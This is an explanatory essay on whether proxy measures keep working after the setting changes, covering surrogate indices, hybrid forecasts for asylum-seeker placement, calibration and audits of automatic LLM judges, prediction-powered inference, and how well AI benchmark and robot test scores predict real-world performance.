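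An index can also be a better target than the raw proxies. The marketing study *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that policies chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, but a policy chosen with a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the index to 200 past Netflix experiments to see which changes the company would have launched. Of the changes it would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit in the two-month results. The index identified 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit at two months. This accuracy may be good enough for a company that can reverse a launch, but two months is a short wait compared with nine years.

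### Three ways the assumptions fail

The standard index assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results. A training course that has ended may satisfy this assumption, but a new product feature stays in place and keeps affecting people after the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the index then estimates what would happen if the company removed the feature at the end of the test. Users may also lose interest in a new feature or take months to learn to use it.

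One method uses each period's measurements to forecast the next while the treatment continues. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, it reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simple extrapolation methods. It can work only if the relationships seen during the test persist afterwards.

Another problem is confounding by hidden causes, which is one way the surrogate paradox can arise. For example, motivation may help people find work sooner and also earn more money years later. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such confounding can exaggerate estimates of long-term effects.

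Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, use two indirect indicators of the hidden cause. One, W, could be a test score from before the training, and the other, Z, a later survey of confidence in looking for work. Z must have no link to the long-term outcome except through the hidden cause and the variables already in the model. They look for a function h that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

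in the older records. If Z still helps to predict earnings at a given s and x, the hidden cause must be responsible, and h has to use W to account for it. They then use h in the experiment in place of the ordinary index.

They tested this on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The short-term measurements came from the second and third years and the outcomes from the fourth. Standard errors are in brackets.

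| Method | Effect on weekly earnings ($) | Effect on share of weeks employed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured directly | 15.30 (5.49) | 2.87 (1.14) |
| Standard surrogate index | 7.05 (3.70) | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Proximal surrogate index | 16.43 (7.92) | 3.50 (1.96) |

The proximal estimates were much closer to the measured effects, but less precise. The standard index gave estimates that were too low here, so hidden causes do not always lead to exaggeration. The two indicators were a high-school equivalency certificate and having English as a mother tongue, and the second could plausibly affect later earnings directly. Hung and Chen also created their two samples by randomly splitting one experiment, which guaranteed that the samples were comparable. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the method works in a changed environment. It would work there only if the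 same short-term results, characteristics and hidden causes still led to the same outcomes.

The third problem is that different experiments can follow different patterns over time. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, the rule that predicts later outcomes from early ones would also predict later treatment effects from early effects. They tested this implication and rejected it (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). For each of about 1,000 targets, they also compared the 50 most similar results with the rest. In roughly 77% of cases, the two groups followed significantly different patterns.

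Hartog and colleagues propose an alternative that treats each past experiment as a single data point. It finds the past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path to those of the new one, then uses them to estimate how early effects predict the later effect. It doesn't need to assume surrogacy, because the past experiments measured long-term effects directly. When it used days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55, it was more accurate than two methods that predict the outcomes of treated and untreated users and then subtract one from the other. Hartog and colleagues had only daily averages, so they could not compare it with the standard index, which needs data on individual users.

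The new experiment must still resemble the old ones, as with the resilience measures that use several trials. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Even if antibody levels were a good proxy in the trials of 2020 and 2021, that would not justify relying on them for a new variant.

### Three forecasts for asylum seekers

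*Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examines how much error a changing environment causes, instead of requiring comparability. Its main example is an algorithm that assigns asylum seekers to regions of a country according to where they are most likely to find work. The outcome is employment over the first two years, so the most recent people with complete outcomes arrived two years ago, and the labour market may have changed since. One-year results are available for people who arrived last year.

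Write Y for the two-year outcome, S for the one-year outcome and X for a person's characteristics. The subscripts −2 and −1 stand for people who arrived two years ago and last year. There are three ways to forecast Y for someone arriving now:

- The *old-data* forecast is E₋₂[Y | X], the two-year outcome of similar people who arrived two years ago.
- The *proxy* forecast is E₋₁[S | X], the one-year outcome of similar people who arrived last year.
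- The *hybrid* forecast is E₋₁[ E₋₂[Y | S, X] | X ]. It learns from the older group how one-year results lead to two-year results, then applies that link to last year's one-year results.

Suppose 40% of similar people who arrived two years ago had a job after one year. Of those, 80% also had a job after two years, compared with 20% of the rest. The old-data forecast is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. If 60% of last year's arrivals had a job after one year, the proxy forecast is 60% and the hybrid forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%.

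### The error of each forecast

Bansak and colleagues assume that, for people with given characteristics, the probability p of any outcome changes by a random amount each year. The change averages zero, is unrelated to the previous year's change and has variance κ·p(1 − p), where κ is the strength of the shift. With κ = 0.01, an employment rate of 44% typically moves by √(0.01 × 0.44 × 0.56), or about 5 percentage points, from one year to the next.

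Let a be the strength of the shift between two years ago and last year, and b the strength of the shift between last year and now. With unlimited data, and ignoring a small term of order a·b, the mean squared errors are:

- Old data: a·Var(Y | X) + b·Var(Y | X)
- Proxy: average of (E[Y − S | X])² + a·Var(Y − S | X) + b·Var(Y | X)
- Hybrid: a·Var(Y | S, X) + b·Var(Y | X)

The averages and variances all refer to the older group. The last term is the same for all three because nobody has seen outcomes for this year's arrivals. Var(Y | X) is the variation in outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics. This variation comes from unrecorded causes, and the more they affect outcomes, the more a shift in them can change the average.

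The proxy's first term is the average gap between one-year and two-year results, which would exist even if nothing changed. Its second term reflects changes in that gap after the older group arrived. The hybrid has no such gap, and the earlier shift affects it only through Var(Y | S, X), the variation in the two-year result Y that remains once we know the one-year result S as well as X. This can't exceed Var(Y | X), because extra information never increases the remaining variation on average. It also can't exceed Var(Y − S | X), because the hybrid uses the best prediction of Y from S and X.

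In the example, Var(Y | X) is 0.246, Var(Y − S | X) is 0.198 and Var(Y | S, X) is 0.16. The squared gap is (0.44 − 0.40)² = 0.0016. Bansak and colleagues first rescale the proxy to make the gap as small as possible. The example omits this step. The table gives the mean squared errors when b = 0.01.

| Earlier shift | Old data | Proxy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.0060 | 0.0041 |
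| a = 0.04 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 | 0.0089 |

The old-data forecast is better than the proxy forecast when the earlier shift is small, but slightly worse when the shift is larger. The hybrid is best in both cases. It would equal the old-data forecast if the proxy were useless and the proxy forecast if the proxy were perfect.

With limited data, the old-data forecast can be more accurate than the hybrid if the environment hardly changes and there are many more old records than new ones. Bansak and colleagues also prove that the hybrid is at least as good under less regular random shifts, but only if the link from S to Y stays the same, which is a version of comparability.

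### Results from the Netherlands and Tennessee

The Dutch data covered about 46,000 people who received asylum permits between January 2014 and August 2018. Bansak and colleagues forecast employment in 35 labour-market regions for those who arrived between June and August 2018, using only outcomes that would have been available then. Employment had become harder to predict from old data. Models trained on arrivals from June 2015 to May 2016 explained 8.1% of the variation in two-year outcomes among the next year's arrivals, while models trained on that next year's arrivals explained 12.6%.

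They also created harder versions of the problem. Shuffling the one-year outcomes of half the people weakened the proxy, and shuffling the characteristics of half the older group added shift. The table shows mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

| Data | Old data | Proxy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker proxy | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| More shift | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
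| Both | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

On the actual data, the hybrid had 25% less error than the old-data forecast and 20% less than the proxy. The proxy was unusually strong because the first year is half of the two-year outcome.

Better forecasts matter only if they lead to better placements. Under the existing system, people worked 14.26% of the time in their first two years. Placing them by any of the three forecasts raised estimated employment, with the hybrid first, the proxy close behind and old data third. When the researchers added more shift, the proxy did slightly better than the hybrid, but the difference was not significant. The proxy probably did so well because placement depends on comparing regions, and a forecast that is off by the same amount in every region can still pick the best one. The researchers did not place anyone, so these gains are estimates. They come from a model fitted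 later to all the data, including the 2018 arrivals' own outcomes.

The second study used data on 3,033 pupils from Project STAR, an experiment on class size in Tennessee in the late 1980s, to predict second-grade test scores. The proxies ranged from kindergarten attendance, which had a correlation of 0.18 with those scores, to first-grade results on the same test, with a correlation of 0.81. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the hybrid was the best or about equal to the best for every proxy and every amount of shift. With first-grade maths as the proxy (correlation 0.72) and more than half the records shuffled, it explained over twice as much variation as the old-data forecast. Under the strongest shifts, no method produced useful predictions.

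In the Tennessee study, the researchers created the shift by randomly shuffling pupils' characteristics, so the results support the theory for random changes but aren't evidence that real changes in schools are random. The Dutch study is better evidence on that question because its main comparison used real changes, though only for one group of arrivals in one country.

### Are social changes random?

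Bansak and colleagues argue that social and economic changes are often the sum of many small causes. Because nobody chooses these changes to make a forecast fail, the researchers consider worst-case methods too pessimistic for such settings. They also note that these methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training in practice.

A worst-case evaluation can be much more pessimistic than the random-shift model when shocks cancel out. Suppose there are 100 equally large groups of asylum seekers and each group's employment rate typically moves by 5 percentage points. If the movements are independent, the overall rate typically moves by only 5/√100 = 0.5 points. A worst-case evaluation that lets every group's rate move by 5 points would assume that they all fall together, lowering the overall rate by the full 5 points. The random-shift model also allows for shocks that move most groups in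 the same direction, such as a recession, and much less cancels out in that case.

The model is less suitable when changes are large or follow a trend. Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that a new technology could disrupt an economy so much that all the old data become useless. A steady trend also violates their assumptions unless the model's inputs capture it. If the share with a job after one year rises from 40% to 60% to 80%, the hybrid forecasts 56% for this year's arrivals, but if the old link still holds, the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

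The policy itself can also cause changes that complicate its evaluation. If officials rewarded regions for one-year employment, regions might push people into jobs that end soon after, which would weaken the link the hybrid relies on. An algorithm that sends many similar people to the same region could also make jobs there harder to find. The Dutch analysis limited how many people each region received, but assumed that one person's placement did not affect another's chances.

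A temporary shock can make the newest data the worst guide to the next group's outcomes. Bansak and colleagues give the example of a pandemic that changes last year's results but ends before the next group arrives. Suppose only 20% of last year's arrivals had a job after one year, but conditions have returned to those of two years ago. The proxy forecasts 20% and the hybrid forecasts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, while the old-data forecast of 44% is correct. If the pandemic has instead changed the labour market permanently, the hybrid's forecast is better than the old-data forecast. The placement office has to choose between these two forecasts before it knows any of the new arrivals' outcomes.

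## Can a small sample of real outcomes show that a proxy has failed?

Unlike the placement office, many organisations can measure the true outcome quickly, but doing so is expensive. They can measure it for a few cases in the new setting and see how far off the forecast is. The invented company, for example, could follow up a hundred customers.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this idea into a procedure for automatic judges.

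### Calibrate, then audit

1. Score many answers from one policy with the judge, and get trusted labels for a small random share of them.
2. From the labelled answers, learn f(s, x), the label to expect for an answer with score s and other features x.
3. For each new policy, generate fresh answers, score them and average f. This is the estimate of the policy's value.
4. Label a small random sample of the new policy's answers and calculate the *residual*, Y − f(S, X), for each.
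5. Test whether the average residual differs from zero. If it doesn't detectably differ, keep the estimate. If it does, recalibrate with labels from the new policy or withhold the estimate.

The second step works like the surrogate index. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose answers that score 0.6 have an average label of 0.55, and an equal number that score 0.7 have an average label of 0.50. The curve then assigns 0.525 to both groups. They recommend including answer length in x, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality.

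The fourth and fifth steps are the *audit*. They check transport, the property that a calibration learned in one setting stays correct on average in another. For any policy,

E[Y] − E[f(S, X)] = E[Y − f(S, X)].

The left side is the policy's true value minus its estimated value, and the right side is its average residual. The two are equal because a difference between averages is the average of the differences. A random sample of residuals therefore measures the error in the estimate, whatever caused it. The test is also less demanding than surrogacy, because f can be wrong for particular scores as long as its errors average out for the policy being judged.

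Suppose the hypothetical company calibrates its judge on policy A in development, where the problem was solved in 96% of the cases the judge passed, and then tries both policies on deployment requests.

| | Calibrated estimate | True outcome | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Policy B | 0.68 | 0.69 | +0.01 |

The calibrated estimates still rank A first, but adding the average residuals puts B ahead. The company can estimate those averages from a sample without knowing that hard requests cause the residuals.

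### The test on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. They compared five policies: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a policy designed to give unhelpful, confusing answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The trusted labels were quality scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

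The table gives averages over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers. Ranking accuracy is the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order. The last two columns leave out the unhelpful policy.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Typical error | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Calibrated on score | 91.8% | 0.022 | about 95% |
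| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 | about 95% |
| Old answers, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.160 | 98% |
| Old answers, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 | 99% |

Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the ranking. Raw scores already ordered nine in ten pairs correctly, but their confidence intervals never contained the true value because they accounted only for sampling error, not for bias in the average.

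Calibrated intervals can also be too narrow because the calibration curve is estimated from a limited number of labels. In tests with different sample sizes, intervals that treated the curve as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to about 95% by repeatedly resampling the prompts, refitting the curve each time and correcting for its average error on labelled answers.

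The best results, with 99% ranking accuracy, came from using the full set of prompts and labels for 5% of one policy's answers, or about 250 answers. The labels and judge scores cost $4.05, compared with $55 to have GPT-5 label every answer.

In the audit, the three other policies passed with residuals centred on zero, but the unhelpful policy's residuals averaged −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge had greatly overrated its answers, even though the prompts were the same for every policy. Landesberg and Narayan say that the ranking was still right, because the unhelpful policy's value of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75. They call 0.48 the corrected value, but it is probably the estimate before correction. If it were the corrected value, the original estimate would have been about 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful policy first and put four of the ten pairs in the wrong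 order. That doesn't fit the high ranking accuracy.

The trusted labels came from GPT-5, a language model, so they are a proxy too. The 95% figure means the intervals usually contained GPT-5's average score, which may differ from what users would have said. If GPT-5 and the judge both overrate long answers, the residuals can average zero while both are wrong. Landesberg and Narayan treat the choice of labels as a question of governance outside their method. They also ran a smaller test on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works. When at least 10% of answers had labels, calibration reduced the error by 32% to 84% for the policies that passed the audit. GPT-4o mini, judging its own code, failed the audit with an average residual of −0.065.

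### When the share of good answers changes

A calibration can fail even if the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rates as before. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and half the answers in the calibration data are good. An answer that passes then has a 67% chance of being good, and one that fails has a 25% chance. If only 30% of a new policy's answers are good, the judge passes 52% of that policy's answers, and the calibrated estimate of the share of good answers is 0.52 × 0.67 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.47, while the true share is 0.30.

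An older correction from medical screening avoids this error by using the judge's two pass rates:

(share passed − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers).

In the example, this is (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30, which is exactly right. The result is less precise than the share passed, because dividing by 0.40 multiplies any error in that share by 2.5.

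Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When the calibration data had the same mix as the test data, their method's intervals were about nine times narrower than the older correction's. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about 51% to 30% or 70%, their method was off by 0.14, while the older correction was off by less than 0.007. The older correction also relies on a transport assumption, that the judge's two pass rates stay the same. This assumption would fail for policy A, because the judge passes half of A's failed answers to hard requests but only about a tenth of B's.

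### Why reweighting old answers failed

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new policies without generating any new answers. They applied importance weighting to the first policy's answers, giving each a weight W equal to the new policy's probability of producing it divided by the old policy's. The usual check on such weights is the *effective sample size*,

(ΣW)² / ΣW²,

which equals the number of records when all the weights are equal and falls towards one when a single record dominates. As a share of the records, it is about 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies.

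With raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% for the three policies that behaved differently from the first. Stabilising the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score raised it to between 82% and 95%. Despite this increase, ranking accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

Nearly equal weights are a bad sign when two policies behave differently, because the estimate is then close to the old policy's average, whichever new policy it is supposed to describe. This probably also explains the small typical error of 0.025 in the table. That figure covers only policies of similar quality, for which the old average is a good guess.

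The underlying problem is that the old policy seldom wrote the kinds of answers the new one writes. Take a set of answers that are typical of the new policy. Let α be the share of the new policy's answers in this set, β the share of the old policy's, n the number of old answers and σ the smallest standard deviation of outcomes for any kind of answer in the set. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the standard error of the reweighted estimate is at least

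σ · α / √(β·n) · √(1 + χ²),

where χ² now measures how differently the two policies behave within the set. Suppose α = 0.9, β = 0.01, σ = 0.3 and n = 5,000, and the two policies behave identically within the set. Only about 50 old answers are then informative, and the standard error is at least 0.038. With 5,000 fresh answers and the same σ, it could be as low as 0.004.

In the experiment, coverage (β) was between 0.19 and 0.49 for the three policies that behaved differently. Landesberg and Narayan emphasise this low coverage, but by itself it raises the minimum standard error only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. They report factors of 24 to 61, so most of the increase must come from differences within the set. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable. For the same model with a different seed, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%.

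A simulation with exact probabilities removes that complication. For medium and large changes in policy, coverage fell from above 0.8 for sequences of 25 tokens to below 0.01 for sequences of 400, and the typical error grew by a factor of 20 to 50. This happens because small differences at each token multiply over a long answer. Reweighting may still work for short outputs or nearly identical policies. For a chatbot, it is easier to generate new answers than to reweight old ones, but a hospital can't collect new patient outcomes as easily.

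### The price of an audit

The number of labels an audit needs depends on how much the residuals vary and on the smallest bias worth detecting. For a 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a bias b, when the residuals have standard deviation σ, it is

(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / b².

With σ = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Bias to detect | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 282 |
| 0.02 | 1,764 |
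| 0.01 | 7,056 |

Detecting a bias half as large requires four times as many labels, so the unhelpful policy's large bias of 0.31 was easy to detect. The company's policy A has a bias of 0.12, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.35. Following up about 67 answers would be enough to detect that bias.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. If σ = 0.3, a test with 50 labels would detect a bias of 0.05 only 22% of the time, and one with 200 would detect it 65% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 280 labels per policy, or about 400 when testing four policies at once with the stricter threshold Landesberg and Narayan use to limit false alarms.

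Readers can learn little from a pass unless the evaluator also reports the number of labels. If 50 residuals average exactly zero, the 95% interval for the bias still runs from −0.08 to +0.08. Reporting that interval is more informative than reporting a pass.

Audits also reduce the savings. Landesberg and Narayan leave them out of the $4.05 cost and expect them to add 10% to 20% at first. At the same price per label, auditing each of the other four policies with 280 labels would add $2.46, raising the total from a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything to about an eighth.

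### What an average can hide

An average residual of zero can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the calibration underrates a policy by 0.10 on routine requests and overrates it by 0.10 on hard ones, and each kind makes up half the total. The policy passes any audit that checks only the average. If hard requests later rise to 80% of the total, the estimate becomes too high by 0.06, even though the policy, the judge and the calibration have not changed.

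Auditing each kind of request separately would reveal this, but each audit needs its own labels. If hard requests are a tenth of the traffic, a random sample of 280 contains about 28 of them, enough to detect only a bias of about 0.16 or more. The company would do better to oversample hard requests and correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall average. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the predictions.

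A separate warning applies when a new policy's scores fall outside the range of the labelled scores. The calibration curve is flat there because it has no data, so by default the estimate is withheld if more than 5% of the new policy's scores are outside that range.

Rare severe failures are even harder to detect. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 280 has only a 24% chance of containing one, and the company would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance. Even if the sample contained one, it would barely change the average. Auditors have to look for severe failures deliberately and should report how many they find.

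The direction of a judge's errors can also matter. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, compared two judges of customer-service agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The judges' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but one passed 17.3% of failed attempts and the other 11.5%. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more than false fails, because a false pass can lead to the release of a broken agent while a false fail leads only to a retry. That seems right, but one judge was right and the other wrong on only three attempts, all of them failures, so the difference in false passes is not statistically significant either.

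### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator who has paid for labels can use them to correct the estimate as well as to test it. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with the formula

average Y in the labelled sample + λ · (average prediction for all cases − average prediction in the labelled sample).

Suppose the judge passes 75% of policy A's answers in deployment. The company follows up a random 100 answers and finds that 64 solved the problem. The labelled sample alone therefore gives 0.64, but it happened to contain too many answers that the judge passed, 80% instead of 75%. Using the judge's marks as predictions and λ = 0.8, the company gets 0.64 + 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.80) = 0.60, which is A's true value.

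If the labelled cases are a random sample, the bracket averages zero, so a bad judge can't bias the estimate at any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, while PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. With plenty of scored cases, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the outcome. For policy A in deployment that correlation is 0.71, so half as many labels are enough. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number by only 9%.

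*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compared PPI++ with the surrogate index and other methods in simulated experiments on new product features. Every user had an early proxy measurement, but only some had a final outcome. When the proxy captured the whole effect and 5% of users had outcomes, the surrogate index reduced the typical error by a factor of 5.5 compared with using the outcomes alone, while PPI++ reduced it by a factor of only 1.5.

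The surrogate index lost this advantage when part of the effect bypassed the proxy. The table covers 10,000 users, 20% of whom have observed outcomes. Its last column shows how often a test of the gap between the two estimates raised an alarm. With λ = 1, that gap is the difference in average residual between treated and untreated users, so the test is close to an audit.

| Share of effect that bypasses the proxy | Surrogate index: intervals containing the true effect | PPI++: intervals containing the true effect | Alarm raised |
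|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 6% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% | 13% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% | 63% |

Chen uses the term "detection-damage gap" for the range of bypass sizes that do harm but usually go undetected. With 10,000 users, a bypass of 9% to 37% pushed the surrogate index's coverage below 90%, but the test detected it less than half the time. With 100,000 users, the range was 3% to 16%. A larger experiment can detect smaller biases, but its intervals are also narrower, so smaller biases are enough to lower their coverage.

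Real data showed the same problem. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the surrogate index underestimated the effect by about half. When Chen took random subsets of 300,000 users, none of the index's intervals contained the full experiment's estimate, yet the test raised an alarm only 22% of the time. The test needed about a million users to raise an alarm more than half the time.

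One reason not to use an audit only as a pass-or-fail check is that a proxy that passes may still have a harmful bias. PPI++ corrects for the bias without first detecting it. Chen recommends choosing PPI++ in advance as the main analysis and treating the audit as a warning. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate after a failed audit, because adding the average residual corrects only the average. Their rule doesn't help when the audit misses a bias.

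In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, PPI++ reduced the typical error by only about 3% compared with using the outcomes alone. Its 95% intervals also missed too often when outcomes were rare. In subsets of 30,000 users from the advertising data, they contained the full experiment's estimate 85% of the time. Only about 0.2% of untreated users bought anything, so the roughly 900 untreated users with known outcomes would have included about two buyers.

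### How often to repeat an audit

Labels also have to come from the right period. In one of Chen's simulations, the treatment's effect grew as users joined, and only the earliest 20% of users had outcomes. PPI++ underestimated the average effect by 34%, and its intervals contained the true effect 57% of the time. When the labelled users were a random 20% of all users, the intervals contained it 95% of the time.

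Landesberg and Narayan recommend periodic audits on fresh labels but don't say how often. The interval depends on how fast the bias can grow. Suppose the company can tolerate a bias of 0.10, its audit may miss a bias of 0.05, and past audits suggest that the bias grows by at most 0.01 a month. The company should then audit at least every five months. If the bias could grow by 0.05 a month, it would need an audit every month, with about 280 labels each time.

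A company that can afford only a few labels a month has to pool labels from several months, but the older ones reflect earlier conditions. For example, suppose it gets 50 labels a month, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the bias grows by 0.01 a month. If the company estimates the current bias from the last month's labels, the typical error is 0.043, almost all of it from sampling. Pooling three months reduces the error to 0.029, but pooling a year raises it to 0.061 because the average label is then six months old.

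A schedule based on gradual drift doesn't cover sudden changes, so a new version of the policy or the judge should trigger an audit at once. The company can look for changes in the judge without buying labels by having it rescore a fixed set of old answers and checking whether their ranking has changed. But if the company rewrites its refund rules, the judge may give those answers the same scores, and only new labels will show that some of the answers are now wrong.

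## Do tests of AI models predict how they behave in use?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies use benchmark scores to predict how well an AI model will do their work. The score is therefore a proxy, the benchmark is the development environment, and the company's work is the deployment environment. A safety test has the same structure. It measures how often a model misbehaves in situations that testers chose or invented, and people use the result to predict how often it will misbehave with real users.

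### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led this index with about equal scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although their index scores suggested they would do about equally well.

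An earlier round showed a similar mismatch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index at the time, while Fable 5.1 ranked lower, tied with a Google model. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model did no better on Epoch's work than GPT-6 Astra.

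Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Benchmarks therefore have a different mix of cases, with little of the hard-to-grade work that is common in offices. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on a benchmark, which is optimisation against the proxy.

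The 17-point gap is an estimate from a small sample. The October round had only 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. If the November round also had 11, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 95% interval for the gap would then run from roughly 0 to 34 points.

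Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because each test gives weight to different kinds of work. A company whose work resembles neither set of tasks would learn more from trying both models on a few dozen of its own tasks.

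### Consistency as an approximate worst case

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models are right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

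The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%. When one success in four was enough, all five scored 100%. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues plotted, this lenient score ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the consistency score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A customer who saw only the lenient scores would think the models performed almost equally well.

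The consistency score approximates a worst case because a family counts as a success only if its worst attempt succeeds. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

average over families of (minimum of Y over the attempts in that family).

Each family is therefore a small uncertainty set, and the score averages the minimum in each set. But these sets contain only the variants and attempts that the researchers tried. Adding a variant could turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, so the measured score is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on the worst case over all possible variants. It can't guarantee a minimum level of performance, which would require a lower limit.

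The errors counted in the single-try score can explain most of the fall from about 97% to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The consistency score is more relevant to someone who needs every answer to be right. In an automated process with 20 steps, a model with a 97% success rate at each step would finish without an error only 54% of the time.

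Neither score estimates an error rate in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to people. Mistakes in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text could see far fewer errors.

High consistency on easy questions also doesn't guarantee high quality on long tasks. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top consistency score, 92.4%. This is the same model that fell 17 points behind on Epoch's work.

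### Robots under controlled shifts

Robot researchers can change one part of the environment at a time, which makes the effect of each change easier to measure. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) starts from LIBERO, a widely used simulated test in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. It adds 22 changes made before the robot starts, such as a different camera position, and 20 that occur while it is working, such as an object moving. The researchers checked that each task was still possible, then ran 17 robot policies on eight tasks.

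Changes made before the task lowered every policy's success rate, by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and changes during the task lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points. The table shows success rates for five of the policies. Its last column gives the lowest average for any of the six categories of change made before the task.

| Policy | Original test | Changed beforehand | Changed during the task | Worst category, changed beforehand |
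|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% | 35.7% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 2.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 42.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 0.8% |

FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points on the original test but lost to it under both kinds of change. The best choice also depends on how we summarise the results. Of all 17 policies, MolmoAct2 had the highest average under changes made beforehand. X-VLA ranked fifth by that average but had the highest robust value with the six categories as the uncertainty set.

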